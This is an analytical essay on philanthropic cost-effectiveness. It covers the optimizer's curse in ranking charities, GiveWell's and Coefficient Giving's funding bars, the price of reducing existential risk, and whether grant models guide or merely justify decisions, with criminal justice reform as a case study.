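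Suppose nets are known to be 16 times as good as GiveWell's cash benchmark, and ten AI safety projects are each really 10 times as good as the benchmark. If each AI estimate has an independent error of one order of magnitude, the highest estimate will typically be about 350 times the benchmark. At least one AI project will rank above nets more than 99% of the time, even though nets are better than all ten.

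The errors in AI estimates are correlated, though. If the assumed baseline risk is double the true value, every AI estimate doubles. Smith and Winkler give a simple case of two equally good options whose estimates are each either too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate has a 75% chance of being too high. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and the expected disappointment disappears.

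If the error were fully shared, the ten AI projects would outrank nets about 42% of the time. A shared error doesn't change how the AI projects rank against one another, but it determines whether they outrank nets. A donor choosing between AI projects can therefore worry less about the curse than one choosing between causes. titotal simulated the second donor's problem and found no discussion of it in Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model.

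### The cure and its condition

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is the same kind of Bayesian adjustment that Karnofsky proposed. If a donor replaces every estimate with its adjusted value and picks the highest, the expected disappointment is zero.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out the proof. Let V be the full set of estimates and μ an option's true value. The option's adjusted value is the average of μ over all situations in which the donor would see V. The donor makes the same choice in all of those situations, so the chosen option's average true value equals its adjusted value. Since this holds for every V, it also holds on average across all V. By choosing the option with the highest adjusted value, the donor also does at least as well on average as someone who goes by the raw estimates.

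The proof holds only if the donor's prior matches the real spread of values. In the example of the three worthless options, a donor who expects values to vary with a standard deviation of 1 will halve each estimate. The winner then appears to be worth 0.42 on average, although its true value is zero. Donors who know little tend to choose wide priors, which reduce the estimates too little.

Technology companies can estimate a prior from past experiments. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested corrections on 167 Meta experiments that the company had later repeated. Moving every result towards zero by a uniform rule brought the results 12% closer to the repeats on average, and a rule that moved extreme results less brought them 21% closer. But in simulations where a few true effects were very large, the uniform rule did worse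 than no correction.

### Chris Smith's objection

In *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, later a researcher at Open Philanthropy, called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Chris Smith was the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models for much of his two and a half years there. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he argued that donors to speculative causes don't have the prior this solution needs and cannot get one. Most charities' results have never been measured well, and many of the causes are new.

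Smith took the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. It means replacing a hard problem with a simple method that needs something nobody has. Smith applied it to using Bayes' rule to decide what to do when one knows very little, where the missing thing is the prior. He argued that treating all possibilities as equally likely does not supply a prior, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution".

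He also doubted many of the probabilities used in the estimates. If asked how likely it is that someone will create a working computer copy of a human brain in his lifetime, he might say 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settle on 1 in 1,000. Nothing in his experience favours one answer over the others, but the highest probability he could enter in a model is 100 times the lowest. If people make many such guesses and then act on the most promising result, some causes will look good only because of ignorance or error.

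Karnofsky preferred to rely on an intuitive prior, but Smith thought that should not count as Bayesian. He argued that anyone who really had a prior could draw it and do the calculation, and that calling careful judgement a Bayesian adjustment makes people overconfident by suggesting that a general mathematical method for it exists. Instead of offering his own formula, Smith recommended using several models, learning more about the subject, and funding some projects that produce visible results soon enough to test the models.

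One reader replied that every method of choosing is subject to the curse, including a preference for projects that look good under many models, since a project can pass that test by luck too. titotal similarly argues that gut feeling adds errors of its own. Another reader said that donors have to weigh options somehow, and that without probabilities nobody would have discovered the curse or could say how large it is. GiveWell mostly accepted the problem. It had spent time looking for a numerical correction but had not found a promising one.

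These replies show that giving up on numbers does not avoid the problem, but they do not show that an invented prior helps. That depends on how wrong the prior is. The right correction depends on the size of the errors relative to the real differences between projects. In titotal's simulation, it multiplies the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. With this correction, the donor picks a grounded project about 90% of the time and makes the right choice between the two types about 75% of the time.

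But suppose speculative projects really vary four times as much as grounded ones. Then 0.8 is the right multiplier for both kinds of estimate, and the donor should follow the highest estimate. The table shows roughly how many lives the donor would save per $1 million in each case, with the grounded estimates always multiplied by 0.8.

| Multiplier for speculative estimates | If speculative projects vary as much as grounded ones | If they vary four times as much |
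|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90 | 620 |
| 0.4 | 140 | 610 |
| 0.2 | 160 | 460 |

The donor doesn't know which column is correct, and Smith is right that no formula can determine this. But in this example, the middle multiplier does fairly well in both columns. A moderate discount for roughness can improve a donor's choices even without a correct prior, although it won't guarantee an accurate forecast.

### GiveWell's defence

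GiveWell faced the same criticism again in 2022, when it held a contest for critiques of its work. *GiveWell's uncertainty problem*, by Noah Haber, shared first place. GiveWell asks whether its best guess for a programme clears a threshold, and programmes with rough estimates are more likely to clear it by luck. Haber argued that this makes GiveWell "risk-seeking and biased toward worse interventions overall". He recommended giving every input a range, running a Monte Carlo simulation and basing decisions on a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th.

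Other entrants also wanted full ranges. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* (2022), an entry co-written by Tanae Rao, explained that GiveWell could use these ranges to make an explicit Bayesian adjustment.

In GiveWell's response, its researcher Adam Salisbury (2023) wrote that it would add ranges to its models but keep ranking programmes by its best guesses. Its main defence was that it had already corrected individual inputs. Besides discounting deworming, it counts only 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements, because the trials are older and the effect on deaths is harder to explain than for preventive malaria medicine, whose trials it takes almost at face value. It also checks charities' reported costs against other sources.

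Salisbury argued that a further discount on the final result would penalise uncertain programmes twice, because GiveWell already adjusts the inputs. GiveWell could remove those adjustments and make one large adjustment at the end, but its researchers have a better sense of how much deworming might raise someone's income than of how cost-effective a deworming programme should be.

GiveWell also treats surprising results as a reason to look for mistakes. If a model puts one programme at 20x and another at 10x, and the researchers don't believe the gap, they find the inputs responsible and reconsider them. Salisbury admitted that GiveWell had not always done this. It had cut its estimate of the effect of nets by 59% in Chad to account for insecticide resistance, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, based on averages of very noisy tests. It had also attributed 2% of young children's deaths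 from diarrhoea to rotavirus in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in the Nigerian state of Bauchi.

Salisbury's objection to Haber's rule is strong, and even stronger for AI safety. With the error sizes used earlier, the 20th percentile is about 7x for nets estimated at 16x and about 140x for an AI project estimated at 1,000x, so the AI project still ranks far above nets. If the range instead covers what a project will actually achieve, the rule becomes too strict, because it ignores how much good an unlikely success would do. Rethink Priorities gave its AI megaproject a 97.3% chance of having no effect, so its 20th percentile is zero.

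GiveWell's own approach is hard to test. Salisbury wrote that GiveWell almost never observes the true values, so it does not know whether its adjustments bring its estimates closer to them. It has no data to adjust for some inputs, such as how many years sooner a policy passes because of a campaign. Adjusting inputs also cannot fix a model that leaves out something important. titotal was not fully convinced by the approach, because GiveWell still seems to compare two programmes' best guesses as equals even if one remains much more uncertain after equally careful scrutiny.

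### What a funder of AI safety could copy

The deworming discount rests partly on trials in which schooling and health barely changed. An AI funder has no similar evidence about the fraction of risk a grant removes, but it can check whether its estimates make sense together. One of the LessWrong estimates has a median of $5 million per basis point of existential risk removed. At that rate, $5 billion would remove 10 percentage points. A funder who doesn't believe the whole field could achieve that should lower the estimate before using it to choose grants.

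The funder can also use the same baseline risk and the same value of the future in every model, so that errors in them don't affect how its AI grants rank. Some inputs would still have to be specific to each grant, and errors in those would still tend to make the highest estimate too high. If the grants are about equally uncertain, correcting for this will improve the forecasts but leave the ranking the same. Berman and colleagues likewise found that uncorrected results did best when the aim was only to pick the right option.

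A funder could have two teams estimate each grant separately, choose grants using one team's estimates, and use the other team's to predict how much good those grants will do. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that this removes the bias if the two teams' errors are independent. It would help with one team's arithmetic mistakes or unshared enthusiasm for particular grants, but much less with a guess that both teams took from the same survey or early paper.

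Better evaluation is very valuable where it is possible. In titotal's follow-up, cutting the standard deviation of the errors from 200 to 50 raises the number of lives saved per $1 million from 85 to 181. At those rates, a donor with $100 million could spend up to $53 million on evaluation and still save more lives than without it. Few AI funders could reduce their errors this much, however much they spent.

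Meta's method is the hardest to copy, since nobody can repeat a grant and see whether extinction became less likely. A funder could still forecast what each grant will produce, such as researchers hired or laws passed, and compare the forecasts with the results a few years later. With enough grants, it could work out how far those it rated highest tend to fall short, and discount future estimates by that much. The discount would correct only the forecast of what a grant produces, not the estimate of how much those results reduce the risk.

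## Funding bars and the value of the last dollar

Whether a funder should make a grant depends on what else the money could buy, so even a perfect estimate of the grant's cost-effectiveness can't settle the question. Ajeya Cotra, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explained its approach in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. If a funder makes its best grants first, the last dollar it spends will do the least good. A dollar spent today leaves one dollar fewer at the end, so the value of the last dollar sets the funding bar. The funder should make every grant that does more good per dollar than that, and keep the rest of its money.

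Suppose a funder can find four projects that cost $100 million each and do 30, 12, 8 and 5 units of good per dollar. With $200 million it funds the best two, and its bar is 12. With $400 million it funds all four, and its bar is 5. A new project that does 10 units per dollar fails in the first case and passes in the second.

In theory, one bar should apply to every programme and every year. If a funder demands 12 units per dollar in one programme and accepts 5 in another, it can do more good by moving money from the second to the first.

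### The bar in global health

Open Philanthropy states its funding bar in "x", the same unit as its lead-paint estimate. One x is the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Open Philanthropy assumes that a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income. Coefficient Giving's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, from 2019, explains the original bar of 100x. GiveDirectly's recipients had about $290 a year each, compared with about $34,000 for the average American. After overheads, the money needed to double one American's income for a year would double the incomes of about 106 recipients. Cash transfers could also absorb more money than Open Philanthropy had, so it saw no reason to fund anything less cost-effective.

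By the end of 2018, GiveWell had found large funding gaps at charities 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and Open Philanthropy raised its bar to about 1,000x. Open Philanthropy had rough calculations for 33 of its largest grants in American policy and scientific research. All 33 passed the old bar, but only eight passed the new one.

| When | Bar | Most it would pay for a year of healthy life | Main reason for the level |
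|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100x | $500 | Cash transfers could absorb all the money |
| 2019 | About 1,000x | $50 | GiveWell had found better uses for it |
| 2021 | About 1,000x | $100 | More weight on health, and more funding expected |
| July 2022 | 1,100x–1,200x | $83–$91 | Share prices had fallen |
| 2023 | Slightly over 2,000x | Just under $50 | Assets had fallen by a third, and better grants had appeared |
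| December 2025 | About 2,000x | $50 | Assets had recovered, but so had the supply of good grants |
| July 2026 | About 1,000x | $100 | Much more funding expected |

Open Philanthropy kept its bar at 1,000x in 2021 only because it changed the unit. It doubled the value it put on a year of healthy life, from $50,000 to $100,000, and began counting fewer of these years for each child's death averted. It considered the new 1,000x bar about 20% lower than the old one for GiveWell's usual mix of health and income benefits.

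Coefficient Giving announced the latest cut to the funding bar in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Some grants that would have failed in 2025 now pass. For example, the lead-paint grant came to about 1,600x with two of its inputs at their pessimistic ends. That was below the bar when Open Philanthropy published the calculation, but it is above the bar now.

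GiveWell tries to set its funding threshold so that funding everything above it uses all its available money. An extra donation mostly pays for grants near the threshold, so at the end of 2025, the threshold of 8x its cash benchmark was a better guide to what a new donor's money would achieve than the 16x average that GiveWell (2026) reports for that year's grants. GiveWell has since lowered the threshold to 6x, which it expects to allow about $90 million in additional grants in 2026 (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

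In 2021 Open Philanthropy modelled how quickly the value of the last dollar falls as GiveWell's funding grows. It assumed that this value is proportional to

1 ÷ S^0.375

where S is total funding. Doubling the funding then lowers the bar by 23%. GiveWell granted $418 million in 2025 and expects to grant about $1 billion in 2026, which on this curve would lower an 8x bar to 5.8x. That is close to the 6x GiveWell chose. In an older document, GiveWell had also expected a 6x bar if it raised $1 billion in 2025, and used 10x once it expected less.

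Open Philanthropy assumed that returns fall faster for research and advocacy than for GiveWell's programmes, with each doubling of spending on research and advocacy roughly halving the value of the last dollar. Halving the bar would then justify twice as much spending on research and advocacy, but more than six times as much on GiveWell's programmes. This sensitivity to the bar is one reason Coefficient Giving's allocation to GiveWell changes so much from year to year.

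### Converting one bar into the other

Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) treats 2,000x in its own units as equal to 9x in GiveWell's, or about 222x for each multiple of GiveWell's benchmark. The published figures nearly reproduce that rate:

1. Doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth $50,000 × ln 2, or about $34,700. GiveWell's benchmark buys about 0.003 doublings per dollar, which makes it about 104x.
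2. Coefficient Giving puts 25% more weight on health than GiveWell does, and health accounts for 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants. This adds 19%.
3. A "fudge factor" of 1.6 allows for GiveWell's greater scepticism.

The result is about 200x, and rounding in the 0.003 would explain the rest.

The fudge factor comes from a 2025 exercise in which GiveWell and Coefficient Giving each estimated the cost-effectiveness of some of the other's grants. Coefficient Giving's figures were 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, and about three times as high for its own. Coefficient Giving gave both views equal weight, apparently by taking the harmonic mean of 1.11 and 3. The ordinary average, about 2.1, would make 2,000x equal to 7x on GiveWell's scale.

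Coefficient Giving's estimates for both sets of grants imply that its 2,000x bar was equal to about 13x on GiveWell's scale. GiveWell's estimates imply about 4.8x, well below the 8x that GiveWell required. These results differ by nearly a factor of three, even though the two organisations share a history, a method and much of their evidence.

At the same exchange rate, Coefficient Giving's current bar of 1,000x is about 4.5x in GiveWell's units, still below GiveWell's 6x. Coefficient Giving expects its $1 billion to narrow the gap. If GiveWell does not lower its bar further, Coefficient Giving will consider raising its own or sending GiveWell more money.

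### Cotra's $20 billion per basis point

Cotra looked for a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", a way to reduce existential risk that could absorb a very large sum without returns falling much. AI safety was too small a field, so she chose research that would speed up the response to new diseases. The money would pay for things like vaccines against whole families of viruses, faster detection and large stockpiles.

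Cotra's calculation assumed that people would eventually learn to contain new pathogens quickly, and that the money would bring this forward by several months to a year. If people learned this in 2040 instead of 2041, the programme would remove part of one year's risk from disease. Cotra put the cost at about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point of risk removed. For example, if the yearly risk were one basis point, a programme that removed half of it for one year would match that price if it cost $10 billion.

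If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, $20 billion per basis point is $25,000 per life, nearly seven times the cost of saving a life with nets in Ituri. If we also count the 10^14 future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, the cost falls to $2 per life.

Cotra meant the figure to be conservative. She thought AI work was more cost-effective, and wanted to check that Open Philanthropy could spend all its money on existential risk at a reasonable return if it had to. A funder that accepts her estimate can reject anything that costs more than $20 billion per basis point, because it has a better fallback. But a project at $5 billion per basis point may still not be worth funding, since the funder's last dollar may do better. When she gave the interview, Cotra was starting a second estimate, which would assume the money was spread over about ten interventions, with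 a focus on AI.

The last dollar could also do much less good than the first. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* guessed that donors would eventually spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on existential risk, and that returns by then would be 10 to 100 times lower than on the first billion. Even correct estimates for a small field can therefore be a poor guide to the bar of a funder with billions to spend.

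### Three questions about the price of a basis point

Sempere collected several figures for what a basis point is worth and found that people had answered three different questions. The table gives rough answers, assuming that 8 billion people each have 40 years left to live and ignoring future generations.

| Question | Method | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| What is it worth to avoid the catastrophe? | Years of life saved × $50,000–$100,000 | $1.6–$3.2 trillion |
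| At what price does the work match global health? | Lives saved × $5,000 | $4 billion |
| How cheaply can a funder actually buy the reduction? | Cost of the best available projects ÷ risk they remove | Perhaps $5 million–$1 billion |

The answers differ by a factor of up to several hundred thousand, but they do not contradict one another. Sempere once calculated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he would not pay that much because excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a funder may value a basis point at trillions of dollars and still reject a project that costs $1 billion per basis point if another costs $50 million. Sempere suspects that confusion between these questions has led people to overvalue longtermist projects.

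Two people really disagree when they give different answers to the same question. The forum user Khorton compared existential-risk work with global health and arrived at $3.5 billion per basis point. Sempere made a similar comparison at the time and arrived at more than $70 billion. Linchuan Zhang (Linch) was answering the third question when he gave a range of $100 million to $1 billion. Another respondent guessed that well-directed money could buy a basis point for about $50 million, then decided that even this was too high.

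Zhang was puzzled that Cotra's figure was so far from these, because grants that funders were narrowly rejecting seemed much better than $20 billion per basis point. The two figures are compatible if Cotra's is only a limit on how bad the last dollar could be, but not if Open Philanthropy used $20 billion as its actual bar, because it would then have funded many of the projects it was turning down.

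Sempere proposed two thresholds for the third question. The lower one is the price at which existential-risk funders could eliminate the whole risk by spending all their money. He put their funds at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30%, which gives about $5.4 million per basis point. A funder who finds a project at that price should support it enthusiastically.

For the upper threshold, he imagined a project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and lowers the risk of a catastrophe from 100% to zero. The logarithmic midpoints of these ranges give a total of about $32 trillion, or roughly $3 billion per basis point of risk removed. He thinks funders should reject anything more expensive, because at that price even much of humanity working on the problem could not deal with the danger. Cotra's fallback project costs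 more than six times this limit.

The two thresholds are more than 500 times apart, and most of the central estimates for AI safety fall between them. For projects in this gap, Sempere suggests using the AI safety field as a benchmark, at a median of $26.7 million per basis point. If a proposal does worse than training more safety researchers, the funder should pay for that training instead. The figure is an average of past costs. Sempere also says the benchmark would need to change if another billionaire paid for all the plausible technical work.

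### How new wealth moves the bar

In 2021 Open Philanthropy lowered its global health bar partly because it expected more money from other billionaires and from the cryptocurrency boom. Then share prices fell, and Open Philanthropy gave GiveWell's charities $350 million in 2022 instead of the $500 million it had planned, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. That November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest new funders of work on existential risk.

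In 2023 Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen of Open Philanthropy explained why its bar for global health grants had nearly doubled in about a year. Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. It had also found more good grants for reducing catastrophic risks, which left less money for global health, and its newer health programmes were finding more cost-effective grants.

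Funding for AI safety has since grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these commitments for technical AI safety, security and field-building:

| Year | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 (expected) | Over $1 billion |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. If the value of the last dollar is inversely proportional to yearly spending, a sixfold increase in two years would cut that value to a sixth. But the supply of good projects has grown too. Coefficient Giving says it is finding many opportunities it is excited about, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. The announcement includes no numerical bar for AI work, so outsiders can't tell from the spending whether the bar has fallen.

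Much more money may be coming. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Giving 1% of the founders' pledge to AI safety in one year would match Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) describes the effective altruism movement as still recovering from the collapse of FTX.

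Using the middle of his ranges, Sempere's lower threshold is about $5 million per basis point. If a quarter of the founders' pledge went to existential risk, the same calculation would raise it to about $24 million. A project that was too expensive when he did the work could then be worth funding, even if it were no better.

None of this money is certain. Most Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the share price could fall before then. Donors may also prefer other causes. Coefficient Giving lowered its global health bar before the money arrived and acknowledges that it may never come.

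Suppose there is an even chance that new donors arrive and lower the future bar to 1,000x, and that otherwise it stays at 2,000x. Ignoring investment returns, a dollar saved for later is worth 1,500x on average, so today's bar should be 1,500x. A funder that treats the new donors as certain would wrongly make grants between 1,000x and 1,500x. Coefficient Giving has another reason to lower its bar, because it thinks grants made now will help charities grow enough to use later donations well.

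### Whether outside donors can do 2 to 5 times better

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) claims that the organization can typically point outside donors to grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last dollar that Good Ventures, its main funder, spends on AI safety. The article gives reasons for the claim but no calculation.

The most convincing reason is that Good Ventures declines to fund some good projects. Some conservative groups working on AI policy, for example, may not suit it. If nobody else pays for these projects, a new donor can fund the best of them, while Good Ventures' last dollar goes to something near its bar. A policy group may also be more influential if its money comes from donors who share its politics or live in its region.

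Coefficient Giving also points out that many charities want only a minority of their money to come from one source, so $1 from a new donor can allow them to accept about $1 more from Good Ventures. This is weaker than it sounds, because Good Ventures would have spent its dollar on something else. If the charity does v times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' last dollar, the new donor's $1 adds

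v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

When v is 1, the match adds nothing. For the donor to do 2 to 5 times better, the charity has to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar, before counting the match.

The other two reasons are that new donors may notice projects Coefficient Giving has missed, and that AI safety is underfunded. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to expand its technical safety grants, and was glad a smaller fund had been active there. But it cannot recommend projects it has missed. General underfunding raises the value of Good Ventures' last dollar as well as the new donor's, so it doesn't explain why one should do more good than the other.

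The claim is plausible for a donor whose politics, location or independence lets them make grants that Good Ventures cannot make well. It is less plausible for someone who gives to the same organisations without changing how much those organisations can accept. Coefficient Giving made the claim in October 2025, before it nearly tripled its own spending. New donors would fund the best neglected grants first, so the advantage should shrink as more of them arrive.

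### When staff time or the calendar is the limit

The last-dollar rule assumes that money is the limiting resource. Cotra said in 2021 that Open Philanthropy was finding far fewer existential-risk grants than it wanted to make, so learning that its last dollar was quite valuable did not change its spending. In 2026 Coefficient Giving named staff time as the main obstacle to doing more.

A funder short of staff should compare grants by how much good they do above the bar per hour of work. Suppose its bar is 6 units of good per dollar and it has to choose between these two grants:

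| | Small grant | Large grant |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Good per dollar | 20 units | 8 units |
| Good above the bar | 2.8 million units | 40 million units |
| Staff time | 40 hours | 200 hours |
| Good above the bar per hour | 70,000 units | 200,000 units |

The small grant does 2.5 times as much good per dollar, but the large one is a better use of the staff's time. This helps explain why Coefficient Giving has moved towards bigger grants. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026, including $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. It also gives the ease of giving money to GiveWell as one reason for its $1 billion commitment. Funders with limited staff time will pass over some excellent small grants, leaving them for donors who have more time than money. This could be another source of the advantage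 that Coefficient Giving claims for those donors.

Short timelines to transformative AI raise the value of money now. If savings grow by 5% a year, and each year there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives and makes further grants useless, a dollar saved for two years is worth 1.05² × 0.8², or 71 cents. A funder should therefore make a grant today if it does at least 71% as much good per dollar as the grants it expects to make in two years. Coefficient Giving adds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so the same sum does more for them if it comes earlier.

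It makes a similar argument for spending faster on global health. If transformative AI goes well and makes the world much richer, poor people will need less help from donors later. Open Philanthropy calculated in 2021, without assuming this, that a funder with about 50 years to spend its money on programmes like GiveWell's should spend around 9% of it a year.

Cotra expected a less even pattern for AI. She thought the best funding opportunities would come roughly five to ten years before transformative AI. Before then, funders would know too little about what would help, and afterward there might already be plenty of money. Her median forecast for its arrival was then 2055, which would put the best years for spending between 2045 and 2050. Coefficient Giving now thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. If so, the best years have already begun and may be partly over,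 and spending is limited by how quickly its staff and grantees can use the money.

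## Whether models guide grants or justify them

A funding bar matters only if somebody turns down a grant that falls below it. Staff who have already decided to make a grant can build a model afterwards that happens to clear the bar, and on paper it may look just like an honest calculation. Four tests help to tell them apart:

1. Somebody made the estimate before the decision.
2. Nobody changed the inputs because they disliked the result.
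3. A low estimate has stopped a grant, shrunk it or ended a programme.
4. Somebody later compared what happened with what the model had predicted.

If a model approves nearly every grant, its approval is weak evidence that a grant is good. Suppose half the grants an officer favours are good enough to fund, and the officer's models approve 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. An approval then raises the chance that a grant is good from 50% to only 51%. A rejection is rarer but more informative, lowering the chance to 33%. If the models approved only 30% of the bad grants, an approval would raise the chance to 76%.

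### Routine calculations in global health

BOTECs are routine in the part of Coefficient Giving that covers global health, scientific research and farm animals. In May 2025, the organization, then called Open Philanthropy, described them as one part of a broader assessment. Its staff also weigh a grantee's leadership and track record, strategic considerations that are hard to quantify, and the chance of unexpected benefits. They often build optimistic and pessimistic versions of a model to see how much the result changes.

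Under this policy, Open Philanthropy can make a grant with a low cost-effectiveness estimate or reject one with a high estimate. That is reasonable given how rough the estimates are, but it makes it hard for outsiders to see how much they influence decisions. The four examples published with the policy, including the lead-paint calculation, are all grants that Open Philanthropy made, so they cannot show whether a low estimate ever stopped a grant.

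One of the four passed narrowly. A group that raises money for GiveWell's top charities had spent about $300,000 and raised about $800,000. A survey suggested that 15% of the money came from donors who already knew about effective giving, so staff subtracted that share and estimated that the group raised $2.27 per dollar spent. They require $2, which they deliberately set high because they expect models of fundraising to be too favourable. A deduction of more than 25% would have put the group below that bar. Some grants will pass narrowly even in an honest process, but many more will if staff adjust inputs until grants clear the bar. A complete list of estimates could show whether an unusual number fall just above the bar, which would suggest that staff are adjusting inputs.

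Open Philanthropy revisited its estimate for a tuberculosis drug trial after deciding to fund it. The original estimate was about 3,000x. Staff later tripled the assumed speed-up, but also thought they should have used a 30% chance of success instead of 40%, and 18 years until widespread use instead of the eight years they had allowed for the trials. They concluded that the estimate should go up overall.

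They did not publish a new total, but their model's assumption that tuberculosis cases fall by 2% a year is enough to calculate one. All three changes together give about 5,700x. Without the longer speed-up, the other two give about 1,900x, just below the bar at the time, so whether the grant clears the bar depends on the longer speed-up. Publishing corrections in both directions is a good sign, but so far staff have only replaced some guesses with others. The trials will show whether the drug works, but not how many years the grant saved.

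Estimates for grant renewals can start from past results. Staff assessing a group that campaigns for better treatment of chickens counted the company pledges it had helped to win, which covered about 34 million animals alive at any time. They credited the group with 5.4 million of these, after allowing for other campaigners and for the work of making companies keep their promises. The pledges can be checked, but the deduction of more than four-fifths is mostly judgement.

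The best evidence that these estimates are informative is that only eight of the 33 Coefficient Giving reviewed in 2019 reached its new bar of about 1,000x. Programme officers had made the estimates before the formal decision, but generally for grants they already wanted to recommend. The organisation suspected that the estimates were too high, partly because many left out diminishing returns, delays and the chance that research would not replicate.

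However, the officers had been working with a bar of 100x and had little reason to push a result past 1,000x. When the bar rose, 25 of the grants fell short. These low results are easier to believe because people sympathetic to the grants did the calculations.

The organisation planned no rapid changes after the review, and gave several arguments for carrying on. A few very successful grants might make up for the rest, and the average estimate, weighted by dollars, was slightly above 1,000x. Working on varied causes would also teach it about grantmaking, build a track record that others could check, and keep its options open. These arguments are sensible, and it had made some of them before the low results came in. But they could be used to defend nearly any programme, and the organisation did not quantify them.

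### The criminal justice programme

Criminal justice reform in the United States was one of the programmes that looked weak against the new bar. A "window of opportunity" for changing policy first drew Open Philanthropy to it, rather than a high cost-effectiveness estimate. The funder wrote that some other causes had higher humanitarian stakes and others were more neglected, but that these generally lacked such a window. In 2015 it hired Chloe Cockburn to lead the work, and described its entry into the field as largely a bet on her.

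When they could do a calculation, staff valued a year of prison averted at $50,000 and a year of jail at $100,000. At a bar of 100x, they could pay up to $500 per prison-year or $1,000 per jail-year, after discounts for uncertainty and for credit due to others. At 1,000x, the limits would have been $50 and $100.

In a 2020 interview, Cockburn said, with many caveats, that the programme could show about 250x, compared with about 1,000x for GiveWell. She believed the true figure was closer to 1,000x, partly because emptying a jail bed for a year might be worth $250,000. For a grant that only reduced time in jail, using that value would raise 250x to 625x without any new evidence about results. Cockburn was open about this and still gave 250x as the figure she could defend. But the example shows how easily someone could make a programme look cost-effective by revising a moral weight.

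Open Philanthropy turned the programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact, in November 2021. *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, by Robinson and Berger (2021), put cost-effectiveness first among the reasons. They wrote that GiveWell's charities could absorb large sums more cost-effectively than criminal justice reform could, and that Open Philanthropy was "accordingly" shifting its future grants towards helping people in other countries. They also thought independence would help Cockburn's team attract other donors and carry out its own strategy, and they wanted to learn whether spinning off mature programmes works well.

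By the organisation's own account, a low estimate helped to end a programme. It had much less influence on the timing and terms. The decision came 28 months after the 2019 review, and Open Philanthropy gave Just Impact $52 million over three and a half years. That is about $15 million a year, roughly 40% less than the previous annual budget of about $25 million. Three and a half years is well over the minimum Open Philanthropy set in 2019, when it promised ample warning and at least another year of funding to any programme it wound down.

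Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, argued that the exit was too slow and too expensive. Open Philanthropy gave roughly $200 million to the cause, about half of it after the 2019 review, including the money for Just Impact. Sempere also noticed that recorded grants jumped in the months after the review. Open Philanthropy's staff replied that the budget had been steady since 2017, and that a grant paid over three years appears in the records in full when they approve it. This explains the jump, but Sempere still wondered why Open Philanthropy made so many long commitments just after publishing its doubts.

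Sempere made his own estimates of what reform achieves:

| Use of the money | Average cost per year of healthy life |
|---|---|
| Reforming the whole prison system | $8,160 |
| Campaign to close the Rikers Island jail in New York | $837 |
| GiveDirectly | $690 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | $245 |

These are corrected figures. Sempere first averaged the cost per year directly, which gave $76,000 for reform of the whole system, about $5,000 for Rikers and $900 for GiveDirectly. After readers pointed out the mistake, Sempere corrected it, which reduced the gap between Rikers and GiveDirectly from more than fivefold to about 20% but did not change the overall conclusion. Critics' models should be checked with the same four tests as funders' models.

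The two sides' estimates also differed much more than their shared conclusion suggests. Open Philanthropy rated cash transfers at 100x, so Cockburn's 250x made criminal justice reform 2.5 times as good as cash. Sempere's figure for the whole system makes it about a twelfth as good. No count of prison-years averted was available to settle the matter. Robinson and Berger credited the team with notable wins, influencing the field and attracting other donors, but did not compare its results with the original estimates. Another critic thought that healthy life-years were the wrong measure because the programme was trying to build a movement that would make later reforms cheaper.

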